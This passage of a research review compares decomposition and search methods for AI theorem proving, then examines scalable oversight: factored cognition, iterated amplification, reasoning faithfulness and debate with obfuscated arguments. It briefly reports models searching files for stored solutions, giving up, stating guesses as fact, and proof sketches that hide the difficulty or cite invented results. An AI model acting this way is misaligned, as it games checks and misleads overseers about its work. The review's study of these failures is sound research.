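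Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed Recursive Language Models in late 2025. In this design, a program stores a long input outside the model, and the model writes code to inspect parts of the input, pass pieces to further model calls and combine the answers. The model can therefore choose a different split for each input.

| System | Who chooses the split? | Does it search over alternative splits? | How do the parts come together? |
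|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of Problems | A fixed rule or a prompted model, with the size of the tree set in advance | No | A model merges the answers level by level |
| ADaPT | The model, after a failed attempt | No, though a plan can include "or" options | A program applies the plan's "and" and "or" |
| Recursive Language Models | The model, in code it writes | No, though the model can decide to try again | The model's code, or the model itself |

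All three decompose problems recursively but do not search. If a split turns out to be bad, no outside program keeps a list of other splits to return to. MAKER, which uses a single hand-written split, has the same limitation.

### What makes a domain suitable

Four properties account for much of the difference between these domains:

| | Lean proofs | Chemical synthesis | Simulated homes | Ordinary-language tasks |
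|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a program check a split in advance? | Yes | Only by prediction | It can check each action against the rules | Rarely |
| Are the subproblems independent? | Usually | Only partly | No, each action changes the situation | Sometimes |
| Can a program test the leaves? | Yes | It can check that they are for sale | Yes, if the recorded facts are right | Only for some tasks |
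| What does a wrong answer cost? | Computing time | Laboratory time and materials | A failed simulation | It depends on the use, and the error may go unnoticed |

A program planning a chemical synthesis can look up every starting material in a catalogue, but it can only estimate whether the reactions will work. A search that stops once every starting material is for sale can therefore return an impossible route. In mathematics, Lean rejects an invalid split as soon as it is proposed.

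Subproblems in chemistry are also less independent than they appear in the AND/OR tree. Chemists can make two precursors separately, but once they join them, a group left over from one can interfere with a later reaction. ReTRACE's exposed acid group was a problem of this kind. Adding up scores for separate reactions misses such problems, so a planner also needs to judge the whole route. Actions in the simulated homes depend on each other even more, but the rules specify exactly how, and the planner can track every change.

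How much a wrong answer matters depends partly on who uses it. With Claude Opus 4.8 as controller, ReTRACE's first route passed the audit for 70.0% of the Retro* molecules, and at least one of its top ten routes passed for 87.4%. The longer list is useful to a chemist who can read ten routes and discard the bad ones, but not to an automated laboratory that would run only the first.

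## Does a fixed search still help when the model is strong?

Language models in 2023 rarely recovered from a bad first step, so a program that remembered the alternatives was clearly useful. A strong model in late 2026 can do much of this itself. With access to Lean, it can write a proof sketch, work on the lemmas, read the error messages and start again with another plan, all in one session. An external search may add nothing, or may keep the model working on parts of a plan it would otherwise have dropped. The argument for keeping the search is that a long session fills up with failed attempts, and the model may stick to its first idea for too long.

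*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) connects the dispute to the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 argument that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. If that holds here, hand-written rules for searching proofs will lose their value as models improve.

Recent experiments compare systems with different kinds of controller:

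- A *fixed controller* is a program that follows rules its designers wrote in advance, as in LEVER.
- A *model-run controller* is a language model that reads the state of the whole proof and chooses what to do next.
- A *simple loop* has no separate controller. One model works on the proof, while a program runs Lean and tells the model to continue.

### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind project with four agents all built around Gemini 3.1 Pro.

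The basic agent is a loop in which the model edits a Lean sketch over many turns and sees Lean's output after each one. If gaps remain when the episode ends, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next episode starts from there. Several copies can run at once, but they share no information.

The full agent adds a shared collection of sketches and AlphaProof, a specialised prover that searches over individual Lean steps. A cheaper model compares the sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and a program turns the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A formula similar to PUCT then picks the sketches that the copies see next. A copy can send AlphaProof the open lemmas in a sketch and get back a proof, a disproof or a failure. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a later test of simpler agents on similar problems, the system stores AlphaProof's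 verdicts where every copy can use them. The two remaining agents each have one of these additions.

This is a search over splits, since every sketch is a split. Unlike AO*, it rates each sketch as a whole and never adds up the costs of the lemmas.

One of the problems, Erdős 125, concerns the sums of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether these sums have positive lower density, which roughly means that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the integers up to N for every large N. In an example run, AlphaProof proved every lemma in the sketch but one. The model assessed this lemma as too large and split it into new lemmas, including one that some powers of 3 and 4 nearly coincide and another about the gaps between the sums at those points. AlphaProof proved the new lemmas, which showed that the lower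 density is zero.

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

They then gave the nine solved Erdős problems to the other agents, and the basic agent also proved all nine. In a detailed comparison of six of them, the full agent was two to five times cheaper on Erdős 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on the other four. Search could not make up for a weak model. AlphaProof on its own and the basic agent with smaller Gemini models both failed to solve any of the nine.

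The choice of problems favours the full agent, because it had already solved all nine. If the basic agent could have solved some of the other 344, the comparison would not show it. The costs also exclude unsuccessful groups of attempts. Even so, Tsoukalas and colleagues were surprised by how well the basic agent did. They had chosen the full agent for the large run because simple loops had performed poorly on competition problems at the time. They expect the full agent's remaining advantage on the hardest problems to shrink as models improve.

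In a sample of failures, many of the top-rated sketches put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem, even though the prompt told the model not to. Others relied on "established results" that the model had invented. By rating these sketches highest in their collections, the learned judges were steering the search towards plans that only looked nearly complete.

### A simple loop with more persistence

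Moalla and colleagues at Meta built a simple loop called h1. The model edits one Lean file, gets feedback after each edit, and can search Mathlib or test fragments of a proof. If the final check rejects its work, a second model call summarizes the history, and the first model continues from the current file. The loop ends only when the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out. The longest successful attempts took up to 1,123 summaries or up to 95 hours.

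They compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on five Erdős problems, also using Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| System | Average success rate | Mean cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full agent | 76% | $317 |
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

The table leaves out Erdős 125 because all 16 of h1's attempts at it ended in Lean timeouts, so there is no cost per success to report. Erdős 125 is one of the two problems on which the full agent had been clearly cheaper than the basic one, so the best evidence for the more elaborate search still stands.

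On PutnamBench, h1 solved 598 of the 672 problems (89.0%) with DeepSeek V4 Flash, at an estimated $1.08 per problem. Goedel-Architect, which works from a blueprint of lemmas, had solved 597 with the same model at $1.47, using four runs and informal proofs as a guide. Goedel-Architect also tested a simpler baseline, which solved only 54.5% of a 200-problem sample in 32 attempts. h1 did better with one much longer attempt per problem, so the weak baseline had made the blueprint look more necessary than it was.

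h1 does not do without splitting, though. Its prompt tells the model to break complex proofs into lemmas, write a sketch with `sorry`, and prove the pieces. Moalla and colleagues removed the program that enforces a particular way of splitting, and left it to the model to decide when to split and when to change the plan.

The program around the model still matters. On FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63 in Claude Code. Giving it h1's prompt and Lean tools raised this to 73, and it solved 83 with the complete h1 loop. The h1 loop starts another round whenever the checker rejects a proof, whereas in Claude Code the model could give up after a rejection or stop without submitting its proof at all.

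### Maestro

*MAESTRO* (Li, Shui et al., 2026) makes a language model the controller. This model, the coordinator, directs the proof from start to finish and assigns parts of it to other model sessions. Provers attempt single lemmas, planners split lemmas that the provers fail to prove, and explorers look for a different overall plan.

A prover that fails must report what it tried, what was missing, and whether the problem seems to lie in the lemma or in the plan above it. The coordinator can then retry the lemma with advice, correct a false statement, add a fact that several branches need, or delete a whole branch. It can rearrange the proof freely as long as the Lean files compile and the original theorem stays the same. The workers have no fixed time limit. They send progress reports, and the coordinator decides when to stop them.

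To separate the effect of coordination from that of splitting, Li and colleagues also built a fixed controller based on provers such as LEAP, which split a goal only after a direct attempt fails and have a learned judge review each split. These are the numbers of FATE-X problems proved:

| System | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coding agent | 77 | 70 |
| Fixed recursive decomposition | 76 | 72 |
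| Maestro | 91 | 84 |

Maestro also disproved six more statements with each model. The fixed controller made almost no difference, so splitting a problem whenever a proof attempt fails doesn't seem to help models of this strength.

One problem was to find a counterexample to Hilbert's fourteenth problem, which concerns whether certain algebras can be built from finitely many elements. The standard construction starts from a curve in the plane, and most of the later lemmas depend on which curve it is. The fixed controller chose a curve that didn't work and kept splitting the lemmas below that choice until it gave up. Maestro, using Claude Fable 5, also began with an unsuitable curve. When two lemmas failed, the coordinator traced both failures to the curve and replaced it with a simpler one. It discarded 22 lemmas, 19 of them already proved, kept six that didn't depend on the old curve and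 added 11 new ones. Maestro completed the proof 1.4 hours later.

The gains were largest on research mathematics. Li and colleagues tested four models on 89 theorems from recent papers. The plain agents proved 33 on average, and Maestro proved 54. One of the theorems is about families of sets in which any three members share a minimum number of elements. Its published proof relies on two results that Mathlib doesn't contain. Every plain agent failed to prove it, but Maestro succeeded with two of the models, by two different arguments that avoid the missing results.

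### How much computation did Maestro use?

These comparisons did not hold computation equal. In an appendix, Li and colleagues count the output tokens for each FATE-X problem, grouping the problems by how many of three plain runs succeeded. The figures are medians over the problems that Maestro solved:

| Successful plain runs | Model | Plain agent | Maestro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Claude Fable 5 | 96,000 in one run | 113,000 |
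| All three | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24,000 in one run | 20,000 |
| One or two | Claude Fable 5 | 543,000 in three runs | 482,000 |
| One or two | GPT-5.6 Sol | 240,000 in three runs | 173,000 |
| None | Claude Fable 5 | Not reported | 2.0 million |
| None | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not reported | 872,000 |

Maestro does little extra work on easy problems, and on the middle group it does slightly less work than three runs of the plain agent. The comparison matters most on the hard problems, but the table has no figure for the plain agent there. The plain agent may have failed after a similar amount of work or stopped much earlier.

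In the same data, the three plain runs together solved 84 different problems with Claude Fable 5 and 72 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with the single runs in the earlier table, the two extra runs close half of Maestro's lead with Claude Fable 5 and a seventh of it with GPT-5.6 Sol. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rest, because Maestro's weakest run on FATE-X beat the strongest plain run for each model.

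The analysis counts only output tokens, which leaves out the text each session reads. That could be considerable with so many workers and reports. The analysis also omits the fixed controller, so it's unclear whether the controller had as much computation as Maestro.

A better test would compare Maestro with an agent that also keeps going after a failure. Moalla and colleagues happened to run h1 on two of the benchmarks used to test Maestro, with two of the same models. The second benchmark, FormalQualBench, has 23 theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams.

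| Benchmark and model | Plain coding agent | h1 | Maestro |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATE-X, Claude Opus 4.8 | 54 | 83 | 79 proved, 5 disproved |
| FATE-X, GPT-5.6 Sol | 70 | 90 | 84 proved, 6 disproved |
| FormalQualBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 13 | 13 |
| FormalQualBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 14 | 15 |

The plain-agent figures come from Li and colleagues. h1's checker can accept disproofs as well as proofs, so its FATE-X results are probably most fairly compared with Maestro's combined totals of 84 and 90. Using those totals, the simple loop and the model-run controller nearly tie in all four rows. Much of Maestro's advantage over plain agents may therefore come from continuing after a failure, which doesn't require a coordinator.

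This compares two teams' separate experiments, which used different tools and had no common measure of cost. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 solved 54 FATE-X problems in one team's experiment and 63 in the other's, so the set-up alone can matter a lot. h1 also hasn't been run on the 89 research theorems, where coordination might matter more.

### Software

Maestro can also write programs and prove them correct, but the software benchmarks left little room for improvement. Every plain agent solved all 189 tasks in Verina, a set of small programming problems. On AlgoVeri, which covers classical algorithms, the plain agents solved 69 to 71 of 77 tasks and Maestro solved 75 or 76. On 600 proof tasks from existing verified software, Maestro and the plain agents differed by at most one proof with the three strongest models.

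One AlgoVeri task shows why it helps if the controller can revise the program as well as the proof. The task was to implement push–relabel, a standard algorithm for computing the maximum flow through a network. The specification and the textbook handled duplicate connections differently, so the textbook algorithm was wrong for networks that contained them. Two models still wrote the textbook version, and it passed all the system's tests. The system then failed to prove some of the lemmas, and a worker found a network on which the program violated its specification. The coordinator sent that example back to the part of the system that writes code. With Claude Opus 5, Maestro then proved the repaired program correct. A search that could only split the failed lemmas further would have kept trying to prove that the incorrect program was correct.

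### When search interrupts the work

A model-run controller can also make results worse. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at MIT, compared a single agent with several tree searches on 423 tasks of writing a program and proving it correct in Lean. Every system had 50 model calls per task, and the searches had to use some of them for the controller.

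In the searches, a parent model suggests strategies and chooses which earlier attempt to build on. Other model sessions, called workers here, carry out the work for a limited number of turns. In the first version, a branch of the search tree was a partial proof. In later versions, it was a worker's whole conversation, including its failed attempts and library searches.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini |
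|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 95.0% | 57.0% |
| Search over partial proofs | 67.8% | 49.6% |
| Search over conversations, first version | 81.8% | 49.9% |
| Search over conversations, final version | 88.2% | 54.8% |

The partial proofs evidently left out information the workers needed. With GPT-5.4, a new worker made about 11.5 library searches for every proof it submitted, compared with 5.3 for the single agent. The workers were looking up lemmas others had already found. In the first version of the search over conversations, workers that took a new direction still started with an empty history. The final version let them inherit one, which roughly halved their searches per submission and improved the results.

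The hardest part of the benchmark is a set of 62 tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers. After 20 calls, the final search had solved 35.5% of them and the single agent 32.3%. After 50 calls, the single agent led by 87.1% to 72.6%, having solved 22 of the tasks between its 20th and 30th calls. Yao suggests that the agent may keep to its first strategy for a while before switching to a better one. The search tries different strategies sooner, but each decision by the parent can interrupt a worker that only needs more time. The late jump might also mean that these proofs take 20 to 30 calls to write.

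The thesis counts each token only once, even when the model rereads it later in a conversation. This understates the compute that long conversations use, but it doesn't affect the comparison at 50 calls.

### Why LEVER's result was different

LEVER's controller, a fixed algorithm, beat an agent that worked in one long conversation. This seems to conflict with the results from Maestro's fixed controller and Yao's thesis.

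The length of the conversation is probably the main reason. LEVER works in short conversations, and h1 avoids very long ones by summarising its history from time to time. Moalla and colleagues varied how many turns the model takes between summaries. They tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 Putnam problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on FATE-X:

| Turns between summaries | Putnam problems solved | FATE-X problems solved |
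|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 39 |
| 10 | 72 | 65 |
| 200 | 60 | 52 |

Conversations of one turn and of 200 turns both do worse than those in between. With one turn, the model keeps losing its working context, as Yao's workers did. With 200, reusing the context takes little compute, but the model uses it less well. Splitting a proof into lemmas or summarising can keep each conversation at a useful length. LEVER has not been compared with a loop that summarises, so it is unclear how much of its gain depends on the search.

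The strength of the model matters too. LEVER ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model, while the fixed controller in the Maestro experiment used two of the strongest models available. Li and colleagues varied GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. At low effort, the plain agent solved up to two problems and Maestro solved three to five. At the highest setting, the plain agent solved all six every time, so coordination could not raise the score. But a weaker model doesn't always benefit from search. In Yao's experiment, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse with the final search than without it.

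Search has more room to help on harder problems, but whether it does depends on what makes them hard. The algebra problem with the wrong curve needed a change of plan, which a controller can supply. Yao's large-number tasks seem to have needed many small repairs to the same proof, and a controller hindered that process.

LEVER can also request a new split at any goal, including the root, whereas Maestro's fixed controller never revises a plan above the lemma that failed. The Maestro experiment is therefore strong evidence against splitting without backtracking, but it doesn't test a full AND/OR search.

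LEVER might have abandoned the wrong curve, since it would not have counted the money already spent on the 19 proved lemmas in favour of the old plan. But its estimates for the failing lemmas would have had to rise until a new split looked cheaper, and the model would then have had to suggest a different curve. The cost rules don't take into account why a branch is expensive, whereas Maestro's coordinator could read the failure reports and see that two lemmas had failed for the same reason.

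### Who should control the search?

With a fixed controller, anyone who has the stored costs and the rules can work out what the search will do next. Some fixed searches, such as AO*, also have guarantees. A model-run controller has no such guarantees, and its next step can't be worked out in this way. It may make a different decision when it is given the same proof again, skip a promising branch, or delete a lemma that the proof later needs.

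Losing AO*'s guarantee of an optimal solution matters less in practice than in theory, because the guarantee covers only the splits already in the graph and depends on estimates that LEVER couldn't reliably supply.

Unpredictable behaviour is the more practical concern. Moalla and colleagues saw models give up on problems as too hard, or use a Lean tool to search the computer's files for a stored solution. The model that wrote the summaries sometimes stated a guess as fact or repeated a decision to give up, and the next round would then have treated it as settled. Moalla and colleagues changed the prompts to discourage these behaviours. They also did not let the model decide when to stop; the loop ends only when a proof is accepted or the budget runs out.

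The final check is the same no matter what runs the search. A claim by Maestro's coordinator that a theorem is false also counts only with a Lean proof. Maestro disproved 22 benchmark statements this way, and most of them contained translation errors. In one Putnam problem, a missing pair of brackets had turned f(1/2) into f(1)/2.

A model-run search can also keep a full record. Maestro stores each version of the proof, including the lemmas and routes it abandoned, and the evidence behind each change, but not the model's internal reasoning.

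h1 works on a single file, but a proof too large for one agent requires some coordination. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Moalla and colleagues, about 10,000 agents worked on the proof, exchanging millions of messages over 88 hours. They suggest letting such agents communicate freely instead of arranging them in a fixed hierarchy, but they haven't tested this at a similar scale.

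The controller's work can also be divided between an ordinary program and a language model. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCo-Prover, which keeps an AND/OR graph for each theorem and a second graph of how the lemmas depend on each other. The program uses these graphs to identify which goals are ready, and the language model then chooses which of them to work on, how, and with how much reasoning. It can send a goal to an automatic tactic search, have another model write a proof, or request a helper lemma that several goals could share. When a lemma turns out to be false, the system returns to the nearest point that didn't depend on it and discards only the work that relied on the lemma.

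On five software-verification benchmarks, CoCo-Prover solved at least as many tasks as every competing system with each of the three models tested. With the strongest model, it cost up to 30.9% less than the best competitor. The approach suits software verification because many of the proofs are routine, and the automatic search can finish some of them without calling a model.

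## Does an explicit tree make AI work easier to oversee?

Even if a strong model can run its own search, people may still want an explicit tree to check the work. They hope that someone who can't judge a whole answer can judge each small split inside it. For example, a reader who couldn't prove that 6 divides n³ − n may still see that it follows from divisibility by 2 and by 3.

In Lean, the kernel checks every split, so people only have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. The hope that an explicit tree will make AI work easier to oversee matters more for questions that no fixed rule can settle, such as which of two public transit designs is better, because a person or a learned judge has to assess each step.

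### Factored cognition

The name for this idea comes from *Factored Cognition*, a research project by the organisation Ought. Ought wanted to know whether many people or models can solve a hard problem together when each does a small task and knows little about the whole. The *factored cognition hypothesis* is that hard thinking can be divided into small, mostly independent tasks.

Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can pass up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you see its answer immediately. If each of those copies can call on 100 more, you have 10,100 assistants, who do more than 2,500 hours of work in total. An overseer would never have to judge more than 15 minutes' work at a time.

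Like Tree of Problems and ADaPT, this is decomposition without search.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method, iterated amplification. A model learns to imitate a person who has several copies of the same model as assistants. One round works like this:

1. A person receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help to answer it. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. After a fixed number of these exchanges, the person writes a final answer.
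2. A second model studies the transcripts and learns to play the person's part, which means choosing subquestions and combining the replies.
3. The second model takes the person's place and answers many more questions, again with copies of the first model as assistants.
4. The first model trains on those questions and answers. It learns to give in one step an answer that previously took a whole team.

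The assistants in the next round are therefore better, so the team can answer harder questions. In practice, all four processes run at the same time.

For the transit system, the person might ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. Later questions could divide the cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Someone still has to decide how much risk to accept for a lower cost. Christiano and his co-authors hope the model will learn such value judgements from how people combine the answers.

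They tested the method on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in the person's role. In one problem, a fixed rule rearranges 64 items, and the question is where a given item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. The program can work out two or three applications by looking up the rule. For eight, it asks where the item goes after four applications, then asks where the item in that position goes after four more. A model that has learned to handle 2 or 3 applications can therefore help with 4 to 7, then with 8 to 15, and so on up to 63.

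The model learned all five problems, at worst somewhat more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that did the splitting, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Accuracy fell slightly at each level, because a question at one level needs several right answers from the level below. No person took part, so the experiment did not test whether people can split messy real questions.

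Iterated amplification may also help an overseer less than it seems to. Christiano and colleagues point out that the splits are used only to produce training data. The finished model answers directly, so it leaves no tree to inspect, and it may have learned a completely different procedure. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the person and the assistants also examine the model from time to time during training.

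### People judging one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested the idea with people, using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

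Each judge saw one step, without the review, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given the subclaims or quotations offered for it. At least four people judged every step. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed, so each argument worked as an AND node.

The results cover about 50 claims, roughly half of them true:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
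|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 82% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 42% | 91% | 69% |

With the full trees, the method accepted ten of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones. This suggests that people with very little context can tell some good arguments from bad ones. But Ought chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing the results, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. With less favourable cut-offs, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. The difference between the last two rows is also too small to show that the extra layer of subclaims helped.

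The judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was usually above 50% even for false claims. A strict cut-off corrects for this but rejects many sound arguments, because every step has to pass.

In eight of the nine wrongly accepted trees, the judges didn't notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement spread around the world although China had banned the film. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both seem to support the claim, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The mistake was in the step from the subclaims to the claim, and the second expert couldn't expose it because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

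Ought planned to try deeper trees and longer texts. The problem is to judge work that no one has time to read, and a review that an expert can read in a few minutes is only a stand-in for such work.

### GPT-3 on nested functions

The research group EleutherAI tested factored cognition on GPT-3, a model from 2020. In the first task, GPT-3 had to evaluate expressions with several layers of brackets, either in one go or by writing out a step for each layer. In the second, each function called the previous one twice, so the calculation branched. One call to GPT-3 listed the values needed, further calls found them, and another combined them.

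| Depth | Nested, in steps | Nested, direct | Branching, in parts | Branching, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting problems helped at every depth, but the advantage was of little use by the third level. As the expressions grew, the share of steps with a mistake rose from 34% to 80%, and in almost half of the deepest problems GPT-3 failed to write the steps in a usable form. On ordinary word problems with five possible answers, it scored between 21% and 22% with or without worked examples, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

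The branching scores may be too low. In the example prompt that EleutherAI published, each worked combination states a wrong value for one of the parts and then calculates with the right one. If GPT-3 was tested with the same prompt, it may have learned to ignore the values it was given.

These results are outdated, since current models do such arithmetic easily. The experiments also measured only whether splitting problems improves the answers, and nobody tested whether it makes mistakes easier to find.

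### Does the answer depend on the visible steps?

A written argument helps an overseer only if it has something to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* when the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. At Anthropic, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways of answering multiple-choice questions:

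- In a *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step in one continuous text.
- In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes subquestions and answers them, still in one text.
- In *factored decomposition*, separate calls answer the subquestions without seeing the original question. A final call receives the question with all the subanswers.

For instance, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model generates subquestions about when each band formed. In factored decomposition, the prompt that yields "1996" for The Shins doesn't include the comparison between the two bands.

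No one can observe a model's reasoning, so the researchers used indirect tests. They cut the written reasoning short or planted a mistake in it, then checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that text. They also added misleading cues to the prompt. In one test the user suggested a wrong answer, and in another the correct answer to every worked example was A. The written reasoning never mentioned these cues, so a reader couldn't tell from it whether they had affected the answer.

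| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one text | Decomposition in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every example had answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

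Separate calls did best on all four tests of faithfulness, though the differences in the last row were small and the gain of 2.1 points was probably noise. When the model wrote the subquestions in one text, its answers depended more on that text than with a chain of thought, but the user's suggestion also did more damage. Keeping the suggestion out of the subquestions seems to matter more than the question-and-answer format. Separate calls still gave incomplete protection, because the final call saw the suggestion and could disregard subanswers that conflicted with it.

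The separate calls lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points compared with a chain of thought. Worked examples without reasoning gave 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the improvement from reasoning. Some of the loss came from subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

If an answer is sensitive to planted mistakes because it follows the visible steps, a reader can learn more from those steps, but a wrong step is also more likely to make the answer wrong. The study measured whether the text influences the answer. It didn't test whether the text helps an overseer, since no person tried to find errors.

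Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, from the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 questions from four collections. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is uncertain whether separate calls still make such a difference.

### Each call remains opaque

More recent studies have tested single models that reason at length before answering. These studies are relevant to the objection that a tree records what passes between calls but doesn't explain how any call produced its output.

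Researchers often slip a hint about the answer into the prompt and check whether the model mentions using it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Still, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study that found QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, although the study used only one type of hint on one benchmark.

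*RFEval* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful when it rewards only the final answer. A model may write down an error, correct it without saying so and give the right answer, so the written argument doesn't support the conclusion. A high score on final answers therefore doesn't show that the model reached them by the reasoning it wrote down.

There are two replies to this objection. First, a call that sees only a small subquestion has fewer hidden influences to respond to, as the suggested-answer test showed for one model. Second, how the model produced an output matters less if someone can check the output itself. A Lean proof is just as valid if the model found it for strange reasons. The second reply is much weaker when another model judges the output, because that model is also opaque and a search can learn to exploit its errors.

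### Knowledge that doesn't divide

An expert may know something without being able to break it into steps that a layperson can check. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which suits decomposition, from knowledge that comes from experience of many examples. For example, an expert can be justified in being 90% sure of an answer because similar cases have usually turned out that way, yet be unable to write an argument whose every step would persuade an outsider.

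One film reviewer conveyed approval by describing a decent woman's run of bad days, with a racist patient, a traffic jam and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph is positive as a whole, but a judge who sees one short quotation at a time can't tell, because no single sentence has much information about the film's quality. Of the 12 true claims that Ought's method rejected at the less favourable cut-off, six had evidence that was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree.

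Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei reply that a split doesn't have to be efficient or complete. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one copy, the result is still good enough to train on, and the next round starts from there. They also note that organisations routinely accomplish more than any of their members could alone. This makes it plausible that splitting can improve a model's answers. But a person may still be unable to check those answers, because the final judgement could depend on experience the person doesn't have.

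Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, raise the problem for AI systems that do safety research. One subquestion might be how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about a different, more advanced model. Experts could disagree about that as much as about the original question. Splitting would still help if each part were easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how often that is true in safety research.

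### Obfuscated arguments

Sometimes everyone involved knows an argument is wrong but nobody can find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem while testing *debate*, a method in which two AI systems defend different answers and a person decides who is right. In their tests, people played the role of the AI systems.

The debaters save the judge's time by following a single path down the tree. One makes an argument, the other disputes one of its subclaims, and they repeat this with the disputed subclaim until the disagreement is small enough to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The dispute might narrow from the whole program to one function and then to one library call, until the judge only has to look up which version of the library is installed.

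This breaks down if the honest debater doesn't know which subclaim to dispute. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can defend the claim that it is prime with two subclaims:

- It has no factor between 1 and some number X.
- It has no factor between X and RSA-2048 itself.

Together, these would prove the claim. At least one must be false, but identifying it would require knowing roughly where a factor lies. The dishonest debater can keep dividing each range, and almost every small range contains no factor. The honest opponent can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest opponent can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

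Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because finding factors is obviously harder than testing for primes. But they built similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs. In these arguments, the debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater assumes the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the procedure. The debater doesn't know which of these assumptions are false, so questioning the debater can't reveal the false ones.

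A person who spot-checks a tree faces the same difficulty. If one of a tree's thousand steps is wrong, checking 20 at random finds it 2% of the time. Lean avoids this by checking every step. Barnes and Christiano conclude that without such a check, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a mistake, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many mistakes. They expect this limit to apply to iterated amplification as well as to debate.

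### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues answer part of this problem by changing who has to find the mistake. Their protocol has two players, a *prover* and an *estimator*:

1. The prover splits a claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

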